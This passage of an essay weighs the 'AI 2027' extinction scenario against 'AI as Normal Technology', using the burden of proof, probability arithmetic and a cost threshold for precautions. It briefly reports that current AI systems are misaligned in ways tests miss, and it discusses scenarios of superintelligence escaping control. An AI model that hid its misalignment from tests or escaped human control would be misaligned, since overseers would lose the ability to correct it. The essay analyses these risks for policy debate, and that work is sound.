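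Narayanan and Kapoor take the other side in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because people have to turn new capabilities into useful products and organizations then have to change how they work. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it. The essay argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

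Each account needs several things to be true:

| Issue | *AI 2027*, ending in extinction | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI automates AI research and soon reaches superintelligence | Even automated research runs into limits outside the AI systems |
| Effect on the world | Superintelligence quickly overcomes those limits | Slow adoption gives people time to adapt |
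| Control | The systems are misaligned, and other controls fail | People keep control, even if alignment remains unsolved |
| Government | Governments do not slow development enough | Institutions become resilient without restricting development |

The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates for strong AGI several times. Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything humans can, faster and more cheaply. At publication, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By late 2025 the dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article by members of both teams. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75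 percent.

Their forecasts then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, unless someone deliberately slowed development, a company would probably have AI researchers it preferred to the best human team at some point in 2027. They were reacting to an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the speedup came from AI.

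Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their thesis. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves it. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending their framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. The announcement came on the same November day that the other team published its new forecast.

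Much of the evidence cannot help a juror choose between these accounts, because both teams expected it. They agree that today's AI systems are misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, and that AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

METR's estimate favors *AI 2027*, because it implies that AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate is partly compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve rapidly, but it makes their 2025 remark about self-improvement harder to defend. But Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers that leading AI agents had written in a test of open-ended research. The recent evidence on the speed of research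 is therefore mixed but leans toward *AI 2027*. It is much less relevant to whether a superintelligent AI would escape control, which the scenario's catastrophic ending also requires.

### Five percent against four

Suppose a forecaster gives the extinction ending of *AI 2027* a 5 percent chance and *AI as Normal Technology* a 4 percent chance. These figures are invented, but an account with several uncertain parts can easily have a probability this low. Four steps at about 47 percent each multiply to 5 percent, and four at 45 percent multiply to 4 percent. The remaining 91 percent covers every future that neither account describes.

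*AI 2027* is more probable than the competing account, at 5 percent to 4 percent, but it still has a 95 percent chance of being false. Lazic explains that the accounts being compared should exclude each other but don't have to cover every possibility. A juror who forgot the remaining 91 percent and rescaled the two figures to add up to 100 percent would put the chance of catastrophe at 56 percent.

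The total risk depends mostly on the futures that neither side has described:

| Share of the other futures that end in catastrophe | Total risk if *AI 2027* has 5% and its rival 4% | Total risk if *AI 2027* has 4% and its rival 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 13.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Swapping the two probabilities reverses the verdict but changes the risk by only one percentage point. A forecaster would learn more by examining the other futures than by deciding which of the two accounts is better.

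Narayanan and Kapoor might object that 91 percent is too large a remainder. They say that positions between the two accounts are surprisingly hard to find, because each account is a coherent view of how technology affects society and mixing them may produce contradictions. If they are wrong, they expect to be entirely wrong. But they also say that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. For example, AI could spread slowly and still escape control, or it could transform the economy within a few years and remain under control. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes another possibility, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, but thinks it plausible enough to aim for.

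### How forecasting differs from a trial

A court cannot leave a case undecided. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that when the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, burden-of-proof rules determine which party loses. The need for a verdict is a good reason to choose between two imperfect stories, but a forecaster doesn't need one and can say that the truth probably lies elsewhere. As Price points out, a government does have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. But it can often take a limited measure first and strengthen or withdraw it later.

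Jurors also have to decide from the evidence presented at trial. A jury that compared the two accounts in January 2026, when the *AI 2027* team was pushing its dates back, might have reached a different verdict from one that met in November. People studying AI can gather new evidence by running the experiment that would best distinguish between the accounts.

Trials usually concern past events, which a verdict cannot change, whereas a forecast of catastrophe may lead people to prevent it. One reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gave the example of an asteroid that people are certain to deflect. The chance of an impact is close to zero only because people will act, so the low figure is no reason to leave the asteroid alone. The reader thought AI was harder to assess because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building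 a good product, so it is unclear what a world without precautions would look like. An estimate of AI risk is therefore hard to use unless the forecaster says which precautions they assumed.

Finally, a lawsuit normally has two sides that agree beforehand on what they are disputing, whereas the AI debate has many sides, and even these two teams disagree about the main issue. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the biggest disagreement is over whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was not a crux for them, because they think better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the systems.

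### When a precaution is worth taking

A government considering a precaution does not need to know which account is better. It needs the probability of catastrophe and the costs of the two mistakes it could make. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means taking the precaution when it wasn't needed, and M the cost of a miss, which means going without it when it was. If the precaution is sure to work, taking it has an expected cost from error of (1 − *p*) × F, and going without it has an expected cost of *p* × M. The precaution is worth taking if

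*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F

Adding *p* × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives

*p* > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 percent. The probabilities from Carlsmith's argument and from the six steps at 60 percent are both well above that, although neither is close to "more likely than not." If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8 percent, which falls between the two probabilities, but nobody knows either one precisely enough for that to matter.

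The threshold rises if the precaution is less reliable. One that would prevent only a quarter of catastrophes has a threshold of 4 percent instead of 1 percent, because it does a quarter as much good for the same burden. A burdensome precaution that makes catastrophe more likely is not worth taking at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably make catastrophe more likely, so they could come to believe the risk is 10 percent and still not support restrictions.

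People also disagree about how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Price takes commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk that might be acceptable from AI that threatens the species. In the formula, a threshold of 1 in 10 million means that a miss is about 10 million times as bad as a false alarm. Almost any story about a danger could then justify a precaution. Price recognizes this objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, and answers that experts' estimates of AI risk are far from tiny. That is a good answer if the risk is around 5 percent, but a risk that high would justify precautions even with a much higher threshold.

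Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry about poorly grounded probabilities of AI catastrophe, because even a small probability could justify drastic measures. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent every future life, and on that view even a minute probability makes preventing it everyone's top priority. Even for people who don't hold that view, a 1 percent chance of billions of deaths could justify a measure such as stopping AI development.

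### Who has to prove what

Many people worried about AI would put the burden of proof on developers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that in mature high-risk industries, a developer or manufacturer must show that its activities keep risk below an acceptable level, and proposes the same rule for advanced AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) says developers should establish that a system is safe when they deploy it and for as long as it operates. It concedes that complete proof is unlikely in some areas, so it recommends precaution against existential risks.

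Price illustrates the danger of the opposite rule with the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and argued against launching. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and the seven people on board died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but when the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's own engineers, they put the chance at about 1 in 100. An engineer who believed the 1 in 100 figure could not have shown that a disaster was more likely than not, but would still have had good reason to object to the launch.

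Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want restrictions must justify them, because restrictions limit freedom. Anyone who uses a high estimate to support restrictions must defend it, including against the charge that it is biased upward. They suggest two sources of bias. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts. And under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overestimates a very rare event receives almost no penalty. They say they would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

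The investor Marc Andreessen also puts the burden on those who warn of catastrophe, arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs his argument, shows that it relies on the unstated premise that the claim about AI destroying humanity is extraordinary. Even if he is right, justifying a precaution may take much less evidence than establishing the claim. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent. Raising it to 50 percent would take evidence about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence about ten times as likely would raise it to 1 percent, which is enough to justify acting if missing a real catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

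Both sides argue from the harm that mistakes would cause, and Price's comparison with criminal courts can support either side. He uses it to argue that the more harmful mistake should determine who bears the burden of proof. But criminal courts put that burden on the state because it wants to take away someone's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions on AI also take away freedom.

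The choice of who bears the burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case. Suppose the threshold for a restriction is a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and reasonable estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent. Neither developers nor regulators can show which side of the threshold the risk falls on, so whoever bears the burden loses. If a government has already lowered its threshold because failing to restrict a dangerous system would do so much harm, it should not also shift the burden onto developers for that reason, because it would be counting the same harm twice.

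Some legal systems divide the burden of proof in two. One party may have to produce enough evidence to raise an issue (the burden of production), while the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the fact-finder remains unconvinced. In their joint essay, the two teams agree on something like a burden of production for AI companies. They ask developers to publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe, and want independent auditors to evaluate those systems during and after training. These requests don't settle who should bear the burden of persuasion when such a report convinces some experts and not others.
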